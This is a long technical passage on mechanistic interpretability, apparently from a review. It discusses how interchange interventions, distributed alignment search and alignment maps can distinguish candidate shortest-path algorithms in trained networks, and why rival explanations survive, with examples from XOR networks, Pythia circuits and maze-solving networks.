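Random tests can miss every case that separates A from B. If each test separates them with probability r, then n independent tests all fail to do so with probability (1 − r)^n. With r = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. When this happens, B scores 100 percent, the same as A. To keep the chance of a miss down to β, an experimenter needs about ln(1/β)/r tests, a rule that Khanzadeh and colleagues give for catching a list of candidates that are all wrong. For β = 0.05 and r = 0.01, that is ln(20)/0.01, or about 300 tests.

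Trying every intervention on a short list is more reliable than sampling from it. In the corridor with walls, 36 random draws miss the one separating combination 36 percent of the time, while trying each combination once always includes it.

### Choosing and scoring the tests

Because the candidates' predictions are known before the network runs, an experimenter can directly choose cases where those predictions differ. Khanzadeh and colleagues trace this idea to statistical designs for discriminating between models, which Box and Hill proposed in 1967, and to differential testing, in which programmers look for inputs that make two implementations of the same software produce different outputs.

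Khanzadeh and colleagues measured the savings on 18 small image networks. Each image contained three handwritten digits. The first determined which of the other two mattered, and the network classified whether that digit was 5 or more. In the images available for observation, ink color tracked the digit's value, so a network could answer correctly from either shape or color. Each test recolored a digit or swapped it for another, and larger changes were given more weight. Certifying a network's behavior on one image took tests with an average total weight of 4.0 when each was the lowest-weight test that separated the candidates. The average was 5.3 when separating tests were chosen at random and 33.9 when tests were chosen without regard to disagreement, so nearly all of the saving came from testing where the candidates disagreed.

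The scores should come from the same cases. A and B make identical predictions on all tests except the separating ones, so the other tests affect both scores equally. If A matches the network on a share a of the separating tests and B on a share b, their overall scores differ by r(a − b), where r is the share of all tests that separate them. With r = 0.01, a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, the scores on the separating tests alone are 90 and 5 percent, but the overall scores differ by only 0.85 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

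The two shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, because the network can match at most one of two different predictions. If both are low, the network probably runs neither algorithm. Overall IIA can still be high for both algorithms, because both make correct predictions on the other tests.

Breaking the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) down by input pair also helps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) records whether the interchange interventions on all of an algorithm's variables succeed for each pair of inputs, and looks for sets of inputs on which the algorithm fits perfectly. For a search network with an IIA of 97 percent, this record would show whether the failures were scattered or fell exactly on the cases that favor a rival algorithm.

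Some interventions that separate two algorithms overwrite several variables at once. In one of the set-ups in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), each test copies a random subset of the algorithm's variables from another input. Overwriting a and b together on the ring separates Bellman-Ford from value iteration, but a test does this only if its subset includes both labels. If each label is included independently with probability 1/2, only a quarter of the tests copy both.

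The tolerance determines which tests are useful. If readings from a network can be off by up to 0.5, a reading of 5.5 fits predictions of both 5 and 6, so both candidates survive. A test is guaranteed to separate two candidates only if their predictions differ by more than twice the largest possible error. The corridor test, with predictions of 3 and 6, is therefore reliable when errors stay below 1.5, while a test with predictions of 5 and 6 requires errors below 0.5.

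Testing only where the candidates disagree cannot expose a mistake that they all share. In three of the 18 image networks, the part that processed the first digit had a bypass. In every candidate, the network used one particular internal unit, but overwriting that unit had no effect. Because the candidates agreed about what the unit did, the loop did not target it. When the permitted interventions included overwriting the unit and making larger changes to the image, 97 percent of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty extra random tests exposed 69 percent of these.

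An experimenter therefore needs some tests on which all the candidate algorithms give the same result. For the four search algorithms, the corridor control that overwrites cell 4 after round 4 is one such test. A network that fails it matches none of the four under the alignment in use, whatever it does on the separating cases.

### Rival algorithms and coarser descriptions

Two surviving algorithms can be descriptions of the same computation at different levels of detail. For example, one description of Bellman-Ford treats two rounds as one step. Each node takes the smallest of its own label, its neighbors' labels plus 1, and the labels of nodes two steps away plus 2. This description has no variables for odd rounds, but it gives the same results as Bellman-Ford for any overwrite after an even round. A network that runs Bellman-Ford should match both, so counting them as two surviving algorithms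 would exaggerate the uncertainty.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of detail can therefore both be right.

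A workable rule is to count two candidate search algorithms as rivals if they imply different results for an overwrite that can be expressed in both. Bellman-Ford and value iteration are rivals by this rule. A recoding, such as a version of Bellman-Ford that stores negated distances, is not a rival to the original because it implies the same results after translation.

A coarser description also faces fewer tests. The coarsest description, "return the correct distance", has no internal variables to overwrite, so any accurate network satisfies it. Its survival does not show that it is as well supported as a detailed algorithm that passed hundreds of interventions.

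*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to measure such closeness without naming the algorithm. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96 percent accurate. Their measure, congruity, is based on whether a network's hidden activations resemble those of another implementation of its own program more than those of a rival network. Congruity is close to 1 if this comparison identifies the program no better than chance, and close to 0 if it always identifies the program.

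Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So the six programs used two broad methods, and narrowing the list to the four sorting programs would be enough to tell whether a network sorts.

### The count depends on the list

Adding a candidate to the list never lowers the number of survivors, because it does not change whether the others match the network. Among the four search algorithms, a corridor result of 6, 6 and a ring result of 3, 3 leave only Dijkstra's algorithm. But Moore's Algorithm A and the faster version of Bellman-Ford that skips unchanged nodes also give these results, so adding them to the list raises the number of survivors from one to three.

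The control in the corridor can separate them if the experimenter also reads cell 3. The overwrite copies a 1 into cell 4 after round 4, just after cell 4 has received its label:

| Program | Cell 3 at the end | Cell 6 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 3 | 3 |
| Bellman-Ford that skips unchanged nodes | 2 | 3 |
| Moore's Algorithm A | 3 | no label |

Dijkstra's algorithm has already settled cell 3, so it doesn't change that cell's label. The faster Bellman-Ford lowers the label to 2, one more than the false label on cell 4. Moore's procedure, taken literally, looks next for cells labeled 4, finds none, and stops before it reaches cells 5 and 6.

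*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a high IIA for one explanation does not rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them. It also argues that researchers who considered only a short list of explanations should report that restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption and not as a finding.

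The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks that could not have learned anything relevant, such as copies with random weights. If Bellman-Ford survived as often in those networks as in the trained one, its survival in the trained network would be poor evidence. Twenty random copies can be enough for this comparison, because they allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

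The count also depends on which interventions are possible. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that interchange interventions check a weaker condition than arbitrary interventions. This is because they can only copy values that some input produces. For example, on graphs with unit steps, they cannot distinguish Bellman-Ford from a version that rounds every label to a whole number, but setting a label directly to 2.5 would.

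### Exhaustive counts in small logic networks

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of the two inputs is true. A candidate algorithm is a logical formula made of "and", "or" and "not", such as "at least one, and not both" or "not (both or neither)". If operations can be nested at most three deep, 56 different formulas compute XOR.

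The researchers tested two of these formulas on the network. For each one, they tried the possible ways of matching its intermediate steps to groups of neurons and kept those with an IIA of 100 percent. After removing mappings contained in larger ones, they had 159 left, including some for each formula. Both algorithms therefore survived, and the 159 mappings are different ways to locate them in the network.

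They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. This search did not use interchange interventions, so the total is not comparable with the 159 mappings.

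In a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas. Four fitted perfectly, with 12 mappings in total. Under the rule that recodings do not count as rivals, the number of distinct procedures is closer to two. "At least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" used the same neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as true. The other two formulas form a similar pair.

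Across all the networks of this size trained on a single logical operation, the average was 2.70 algorithms and 9.86 mappings. Training to a lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms but did not change the number of mappings per algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These totals count combinations of algorithms and locations, so they don't show that the number of surviving algorithms grew at a similar rate.

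Training a network on several logical operations at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network trained on more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer ways to interpret them. By the same reasoning, a network trained to output both distances and paths might leave fewer explanations than one trained on distances alone, though nobody seems to have tested this.

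All these counts let each formula choose its own neurons. With the alignment fixed in advance, some of the surviving formulas might have failed.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Counts of circuits can exaggerate the number of algorithms even more than counts of mappings do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as having two different circuits that both reproduce a model's behavior within a given tolerance. In the strong form, the two circuits also barely overlap. Neither definition requires the circuits to compute anything different.

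Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word that followed the same words earlier in the text. They extracted circuits three times for each of several word-frequency ranges, from rare to common, for a total of 75. Circuits for different ranges had different connections, but connections found for only one range also improved performance on the others, and internal representations could be exchanged between ranges. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

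To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed in six of these networks that the rules used different components, and the same methods then found different circuits and different functions. This makes it less likely that they missed separate mechanisms in the Pythia models, although they could not rule out differences too small for their tests or finer than whole components.

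The Pythia result is consistent with the XOR findings, where different formulas did pass the tests. But it means that finding 75 circuits, or 45,543 interpretations, doesn't establish how many procedures there are. For search algorithms, an experimenter would have to derive predictions about overwritten labels from each circuit, then group the circuits whose predictions match.

### Whether the count has to reach one

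Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which it need not matter that several explanations survive, as long as each one predicts what the network does and helps people control it. They mention that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough for someone who wants a unique one. They question whether one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not identify a unique explanation. They suggest using several independent criteria and stricter tests that account for the whole network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks were tiny, but argue that anyone who expects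 the problem to disappear in larger ones needs to show why. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

How far an experimenter has to narrow the list of search algorithms depends on the purpose. Experimenters can predict a network's distances on new unweighted mazes without knowing whether it runs Bellman-Ford or value iteration to completion. They need to know which one it runs if they want to steer it by lowering one of its labels, because Bellman-Ford keeps the false label, while value iteration eventually removes it.

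No published study appears to count the search algorithms that survive a given alignment. The closest work is by He and colleagues, who looked for circuits in a graph network trained to find shortest distances. Out of 18,240 connections, they recovered a circuit of 10 parameters, the smallest that theory predicts for Bellman-Ford in that kind of network. Their method ranks connections by their effect on the output rather than comparing the predictions of rival algorithms.

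Their network has two layers and so performs only two rounds, too few for the corridor test, but a smaller test would fit. It uses two nodes, s and a, joined by an edge of length 1, with s as the start. After round 1, the experimenter copies a 0 into a's label from a source run in which a is the start. After round 2, value iteration has recalculated the label as 1, while Bellman-Ford, breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm still hold 0. A reading of 1 would therefore leave only value iteration, and a reading of 0 would leave the other three.

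## How the choice of alignment lets rival algorithms survive

With a fixed alignment, every candidate algorithm makes a prediction about the same overwritten activations, so at most one of two conflicting predictions can match the network. But researchers rarely know the alignment in advance and usually search for one. If they search separately for each candidate, they may overwrite different activations for each, and two algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention can then both match the network.

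### Two alignments for one adding network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, using three hidden units that hold x+y, z and x. The output is the sum of the first two units, and the third has no effect on it, so the network computes (x+y)+z.

The units hold 3, 3 and 1 on the base input (1,2,3), and 9, 7 and 4 on the source input (4,5,7). An experimenter who aligns x+y with the first unit copies the 9 into the base run and gets 9+3 = 12, as (x+y)+z predicts, whereas the rival procedure, x+(y+z), predicts 13.

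The sum y+z can also be calculated from these activations as the first unit plus the second minus the third, which gives 5 in the base and 12 in the source. To raise it from 5 to 12 without changing the second and third units, the experimenter adds 7 to the first unit. That unit then holds 10, and the output is 10+3 = 13, which matches the rival procedure's prediction. The same method works for every base and source, so each procedure has an alignment with an IIA of 100 percent.

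The rival can be aligned with this layer only because of the unused third unit. Without that unit, the inputs (1,2,3) and (2,1,3) both produce the activations 3 and 3, so any overwrite has the same result for both. But with the source (4,5,7), the rival predicts 13 for the first input and 14 for the second, so no alignment with the remaining two units could match both predictions.

### Distributed alignment search

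The standard way to search for an alignment is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments*. Earlier studies tried out groups of neurons one after another. DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations, which may run across many neurons:

1. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number k of dimensions that the variable will occupy.
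2. A rotation R converts the layer's activations h into new coordinates Rh. The first k coordinates form the subspace for the variable.
3. The experimenter prepares training examples. Each consists of a base input, a source input and a target, which is the algorithm's output after the interchange intervention.
4. For each example, the first k coordinates of the base's Rh take their values from the source run. The inverse of R converts the result back into activations, and the remaining layers run as usual.
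5. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target, which is small if the network gives the target a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss.
6. The experimenter measures IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in training.

The original study skipped the last step in its main results, which give IIA on the training pairs for the best of three runs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used separate test pairs.

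For search algorithms, the targets depend on the candidate algorithm. In the seven-cell corridor, suppose the variable is the label of cell 4 after round 6, and the output is the label of cell 6 after round 12. For the pair with starts at cells 0 and 3, the target is 3 if the candidate is Bellman-Ford and 6 if it is value iteration. Two runs of DAS on the same pairs of mazes, one for each candidate, therefore train R on different targets, and each run optimizes the rotation to fit its own candidate.

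### What each kind of map can translate

Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map from activations to coordinates. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the experimenter assigns whole neurons to each variable. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The non-linear map is a small neural network whose steps are all reversible, so it can convert edited coordinates back into activations.

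Suppose a network stores a cell's distance label d as d itself, as −d, or as a discounted value g^d. If the label has its own neuron, all three versions pass the same interchange interventions, even with the identity map. With g = 0.9, copying 0.729 from one run to another has the same effect as copying 3 in a network that stores d. The experimenter needs to convert between the stored value and d only to read the distance or set it to a chosen number. A linear map can turn −d into d, but turning g^d into d takes a logarithm. The definition in *Finding Alignments* keeps this conversion separate from the variable's location, so a rotation can locate a label stored on a nonlinear scale.

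The kind of map matters more if the neurons mix d with another quantity m, such as a neighboring cell's label:

| Contents of two neurons | Identity map | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, −d or g^d in one, m in the other | Can copy the label | Can copy the label | Can copy the label |
| d + m and d − m | Cannot | Can, because the sum of the neurons is 2d | Can |
| d + m and g^m | Cannot | Only approximately, for small m | Can |

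In the last row, the experimenter needs to remove m from the first neuron. With g = 0.9, adding ten times the second neuron works when m is 0 or 1, because the first neuron rises by 1 between those values and ten times the second falls by 1. But between m = 20 and m = 21, ten times the second neuron falls by only about 0.12. A linear map that fits small mazes could therefore fail on large ones, while a non-linear map could fit both by taking the logarithm of the second neuron.

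*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an algorithm that abstracts a network still abstracts it after any one-to-one recoding of its activations, as long as the recoding also translates the interventions. But this doesn't show where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. That requires an alignment that assigns each variable its own block of the network's variables.

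### Any algorithm can be aligned with any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map may be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. **The inputs are countable**, so that one could put them in a list. Mazes on a grid of fixed size qualify, because there are finitely many.
2. **Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.** A layer that held only distances from A would break this rule in the four-cell maze, where the distances are 0, 1, 1 and 2 with or without the wall between C and D. A layer that also kept a record of the walls would not.
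3. **Every layer can lead to every output.** For each possible distance, some setting of the layer's activations must make the remaining layers return it.
4. **The algorithm fits into the network.** The layers must have room for its variables in the order in which it computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task** on every input, and the algorithm solves the same task.

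The proof constructs the map layer by layer. In the corridor, one coordinate could hold the candidate's label for cell 4, while the others record which maze the network is processing. After the experimenter copies a 1 into that coordinate, the map converts the maze and the 1 together back into activations. The map can be built to produce any activations that make the remaining layers return the candidate's answer, which is 3 for Bellman-Ford and 6 for value iteration. The second assumption ensures that the maze can be identified, and the third ensures that suitable activations exist. The map thus works like a lookup table, and the network's own rule for updating labels does not restrict the table's entries.

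Breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and value iteration all meet the fifth assumption for a network that returns correct distances. If the other assumptions hold, all four survive every interchange intervention, so the interventions rule out no more algorithms than testing outputs alone.

The fourth assumption can still exclude a candidate. On the six-node ring, breadth-first search with a queue expands six nodes one after another, while Bellman-Ford needs three rounds. A network with four hidden layers can fit the three rounds but not six successive states of the queue. This limit applies only if the candidate includes all six states as variables, so a description that groups several expansions into one step may fit.

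Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. They prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost always satisfy the second when their weights are random and rounding error is ignored. The third may fail in language models with large vocabularies, because some words might never be the model's top prediction.

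### Experiments with more powerful maps

The theorem doesn't show that DAS will find these alignments. To test whether it does, Sutter and colleagues used hierarchical equality, a task from the original DAS study. The network receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Both studies considered three algorithms. One first computes whether each pair matches, another computes this only for the left pair, and the third stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step.

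Using rotations, Geiger and colleagues obtained these results for a network with 16 neurons per layer and an eight-dimensional intervention:

| Algorithm | IIA, layer 1 | IIA, layer 2 | IIA, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares both pairs | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Compares the left pair | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Stores the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The first two algorithms need not be rivals, since the second is a coarser description of the first. The table suggests that the network compares pairs in its first layer and that this information is harder to isolate in later layers. The number of dimensions also mattered, as the algorithm that compares both pairs scored 88 percent in layer 1 with only one dimension.

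Sutter and colleagues found a similar pattern with rotations, but it disappeared with non-linear maps. With those maps, IIA for the first two algorithms was close to perfect in every layer, so an experimenter could no longer use the scores to tell where the network compares the pairs. IIA for the third algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small to find an alignment for this algorithm, although the activations seemed to contain the identity of the first object.

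They also tested untrained networks with random weights. On these, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 percent for the algorithm that compares both pairs. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

The second task was indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and a language model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm stores only the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. The Pythia models tested had 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task.

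With non-linear maps, IIA was 100 percent for randomly initialized models of every size. For the largest model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, a map with eight layers gave almost perfect scores throughout training. A linear map scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

The theorem only partly covers these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. A random network doesn't, so most of the success must come from the map. A similar map could presumably make a maze network with random weights look like any of the four search algorithms, although Sutter and colleagues did not test search.

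### Telling a good alignment from a powerful map

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that DAS can learn it from limited data. A lookup table for known mazes would not help with a new one. Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting. When their training and test sentences for indirect object identification used different names, the learned map failed and IIA was low. But maps in their other experiments worked on unseen test data, so testing on held-out pairs of the same kind is not enough. For search, one could train the alignment on corridors and tree mazes, then test it on mazes with loops or on larger grids.

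Randomly initialized networks can serve as controls. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks on the equality task, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A control for a maze network should therefore match its size and use the same kind of alignment map and the same k.

Researchers can also report the map's complexity beside its accuracy, but it is hard to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older debate about probes, in which researchers proposed several ways to penalize complex probes but never settled on one. A simple restriction is to limit how much the map can stretch activations. Sun and Toneva use linear maps that never lengthen a vector, though they note that the same pair of models can have more than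 one alignment.

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the theorem's construction, but the adding network shows that rival algorithms can still survive. Its alignment for x+(y+z) was linear, but no rotation of the three units reproduces it exactly. The best single direction produces only two-thirds of the required change, so the output is 10.7 instead of 13. But if the unused unit held 10x instead of x, a rotation would give 12.97, which rounds to 13.

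*Parasite Features*, a 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues, proves a more general result for binary variables. A linear map can make a network appear to use such a variable if one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough by the variable's value and another direction controls the output. The two directions need not be connected in ordinary runs. The same is true of rotations under stricter assumptions.

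The main example is adding two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries to the tens. If a model stores whether to carry, replacing that value with a "no" from another sum should change the answer to 81. Searching with rotations did not reveal such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds these numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. Searching with a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates did reveal an apparent one.

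The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the activations, and addition accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not normally use them to add, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers also mapped the model's outputs across the two dimensions. One diagonal separated inputs with and without a carry, while the other changed the answer. They repeated the test with a variable they expected the model to use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. There, the same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

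A similar check works on the adding network. If the experimenter sets its third unit to zero in every run, the network still adds correctly and the alignment for (x+y)+z still gives 12, but the alignment for x+(y+z) gives 16 instead of 13. In a search network, an experimenter could likewise remove activations that don't affect ordinary answers and see which candidates still pass.

Another check is to try to split the variable that DAS has found. In the equality network, Geiger and colleagues could not split the result of comparing the left pair into the identities of its objects. In BERT, an apparent variable for the relation between two words split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Similarly, a direction that seems to hold a distance label could contain the positions of the cell and the start, from which later layers calculate the distance.

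### A wrong model that passes every test on restricted inputs

Even the identity map can support a wrong account if the inputs are too restricted. Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first into a hidden unit, copies that unit to the output, and ignores the second. The experimenter uses only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1).

In one candidate algorithm, the hidden unit copies the second input. This candidate correctly predicts every ordinary output and the result of every interchange intervention, because copying the unit's value of 1 from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0) gives an output of 1 whether or not the candidate is right. It fails only on an input such as (1,0), for which it predicts 0 and the network returns 1.

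Unit-weight mazes can create the same situation. Suppose a network receives two numbers for each pair of cells. The first shows whether an edge joins them, and the second gives the edge's length, with 0 for no edge. If every edge has length 1, the two numbers are always equal, so a network that reads only the first and adds 1 per step would pass every test for a Bellman-Ford algorithm that reads lengths. On the four-node graph with a direct edge of length 10 from s to c, the network would label c with 1, while Bellman-Ford would return 3.

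The comparison is limited because most maze formats have no separate input for length, so the experimenter can't mistake one input for the other. With a fixed alignment, the experimenter can also still distinguish Bellman-Ford from value iteration by overwriting a label. But unit-weight tests cannot establish whether the algorithm adds the number 1 or the length of the edge.

One response is to add the condition to the claim, for example "the network runs Bellman-Ford on graphs whose edges all have length 1". This makes the predictions correct, and an explanation that holds only for typical inputs can still be useful. But the explanation is still wrong about which input causes the output. A longer list of inputs would not completely remove the problem either, because for any finite list, one can construct another network that behaves the same on every input in the list and differently on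 the next.

### Which mappings count as implementation

Philosophers debated a version of this problem before neural networks made it a practical one. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation, because one can always match its states to the computation's states after the fact. David Chalmers replied that, to implement a computation, the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other, including in situations that do not occur.

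In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues develop this reply into a formal condition. A system implements an algorithm only if one can redescribe the system with a one-to-one map, then group the new variables into the algorithm's variables, so that interventions on the system and on the algorithm have matching effects. They regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because its alignments meet even this condition.

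A circuit for hierarchical equality illustrates the difficulty. It stores whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is, but has no variable for whether the right pair matches. The two stored values determine that missing one, so a one-to-one map turns the circuit into one that compares each pair and then compares the results. To change only the left comparison in the new description, an experimenter must alter two mechanisms in the original circuit. Many people would say that the original circuit does not really run the algorithm in the new description.

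Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to accept such mappings if the aim is only to explain and control one well-defined behavior. The theorem can even seem like good news, since it provides a way to control a network in the algorithm's terms. By this standard, a network that solves unit-weight mazes could implement all four search algorithms at once, each under its own mapping.

They want stricter limits when the aim is to predict behavior on new inputs. A mapping that reflects how the network works is more likely to hold for those inputs, which is one reason to prefer linear maps. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. The right restriction may differ between kinds of systems, such as brains and artificial networks. For a maze network, this approach means preferring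 the candidate algorithm and mapping that still predict the results of interventions on mazes unlike those used to find the alignment.

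## What separating tests have shown in trained networks

Most researchers who compare trained networks with search algorithms edit the input, read the activations or remove connections. No one doing this work seems to have tried interchange interventions on a search label yet, such as the corridor test. The existing tests can therefore give evidence against dead-end filling or breadth-first search in a particular network, but they are less useful for determining whether a network runs Bellman-Ford or value iteration.

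### Two networks trained on loop-free mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested two networks that other researchers had presented in 2022. DT-Net is a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run for longer on larger mazes. PI-Net is an implicit network, which looks for a state that another pass through its layers would leave unchanged and computes its answer from that state. Both networks learned from the same 50,000 mazes on a 9-by-9 grid. Walls take up some of the grid's squares, so each maze has only 5 by 5 cells. No training maze had a loop, and every start had exactly one open neighbor.

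On larger mazes, DT-Net solved all 100 tested at each size, up to 99 by 99, when it ran for 3,000 iterations. PI-Net did almost as well up to 59 by 59 and then declined. These results are evidence against memorized answers, but they don't favor any one algorithm, because dead-end filling, shortest-path search and depth-first search all solve loop-free mazes of any size.

Mazes with loops were more informative. Both networks became much less accurate when the mazes had even a few loops, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not help. DT-Net left the loops in its answers, as dead-end filling does. On about 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including on mazes where both were wrong.

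The shared errors matter most because every correct solver draws the same path through a loop-free maze. Agreement was nearly perfect across the range of sizes and loop probabilities, so the average does not depend on a large number of easy mazes. The result rules out shortest-path search and depth-first search as explanations of DT-Net, since both return a single path. PI-Net matched dead-end filling much less often. Its answers on looped mazes looked like those of dead-end filling with some stretches missing, so it does not exactly match any of these candidates.

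The third edit let the start be any cell. Both networks had solved every loop-free 9-by-9 maze whose start had one neighbor, but with randomly chosen starts, DT-Net's accuracy on mazes of that size dropped to 0.72 and PI-Net's to 0.94. Some of these starts still had only one neighbor, so accuracy on the others was presumably even lower. Accuracy fell further with each additional neighbor.

Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes, because it never counts the start's neighbors. DT-Net's errors therefore show that it does not run dead-end filling, even though the two agree on almost every maze whose start has one neighbor.

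One possible explanation is that the networks learned a rule that never discards a neighbor of the start. This rule is always right on the training mazes, where the start has only one neighbor, which must be on the path. On the four-cell tree maze, it would wrongly keep C, the dead end next to the start. The rule fits the networks' mistakes, which are often in the start cell or right next to it. But DT-Net solves some mazes whose start has several neighbors, and the rule would fail on all of those. DT-Net's answers also sometimes lack large parts of the correct path. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures.

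### Evidence about intermediate states

Knutson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schwarzschild and others for some evidence that DT-Net's intermediate states also match those of dead-end filling. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the author inferred the rule from a picture of a network's behavior.

That post describes marks that spread from the start, the goal and the dead ends, whereas *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a network that discards dead ends. A plain corridor from start to goal would distinguish the two procedures. The discarding procedure would have nothing to remove, so its answer would be correct from the outset, while the spreading procedure would need more iterations for longer corridors.

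An earlier maze network, described in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), also displayed an answer after every iteration. By the fourth iteration of the paper's example, two routes extended from the red square, which marks one end of the path. The answer was correct by the seventh, but a few pixels had changed again by the ninth. These answers fit both a search outward from the red square and the version of dead-end filling in which marks spread from the start and the goal, so they are not enough to tell the two apart.

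The hidden activations are harder to match to an algorithm. Dead-end filling and Bellman-Ford stop changing when they finish, but DT-Net's activations usually keep changing. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations on 100 loop-free mazes of each size and examined the last 400 iterations. On 9-by-9 mazes, the activations settled in 15 cases and alternated between two states in 79. On 39-by-39 mazes, they alternated in all 100. This had no apparent effect on accuracy. PI-Net's activations always settled, yet it made more mistakes on large mazes.

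If DT-Net stores something like a map of discarded cells, an alignment must identify it in both of the states the network alternates between. The alternation could also disrupt an interchange intervention. At a given iteration, the base run might be in one state and the source run in the other, so the copied activations would not fit the base run's state. Repeating the test with activations taken one iteration later in the source run would show whether this matters.

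Even when a network's states closely match an algorithm's, the match may hold only on familiar mazes. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* reports an experiment that trained recurrent networks to follow systematic search strategies step by step. The networks reproduced these strategies at test time, but their performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology. They also generalized worse than networks trained only on the final answers.

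### What changed after training with loops

Knutson and colleagues also trained new copies of DT-Net on mazes with loops. For comparison, they trained a simpler implicit network called IT-Net and a 30-layer network called FF-Net, which cannot repeat its layers. They kept the mazes at 9 by 9 and varied the probability of opening each remaining wall.

Opening each wall in the training mazes with a probability of only 0.01 greatly improved accuracy, especially for DT-Net. A tree maze on 5 by 5 cells has 16 walls that could open, so even at that probability the chance of at least one loop is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 percent. Training therefore penalized dead-end filling on about 15 percent of mazes.

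Training with loops removed the behavior that resembled dead-end filling. The researchers suggest that the new DT-Net may have switched to a different class of algorithms, but they could not identify one. The networks trained with loops also did worse on larger mazes, although a DT-Net trained without loops still solved them perfectly. In one example, IT-Net drew a valid path that was not the shortest, which is evidence against both dead-end filling and exact shortest-path search in that network. The study did not compare these networks with depth-first search.

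### A network that infers reachability from distance

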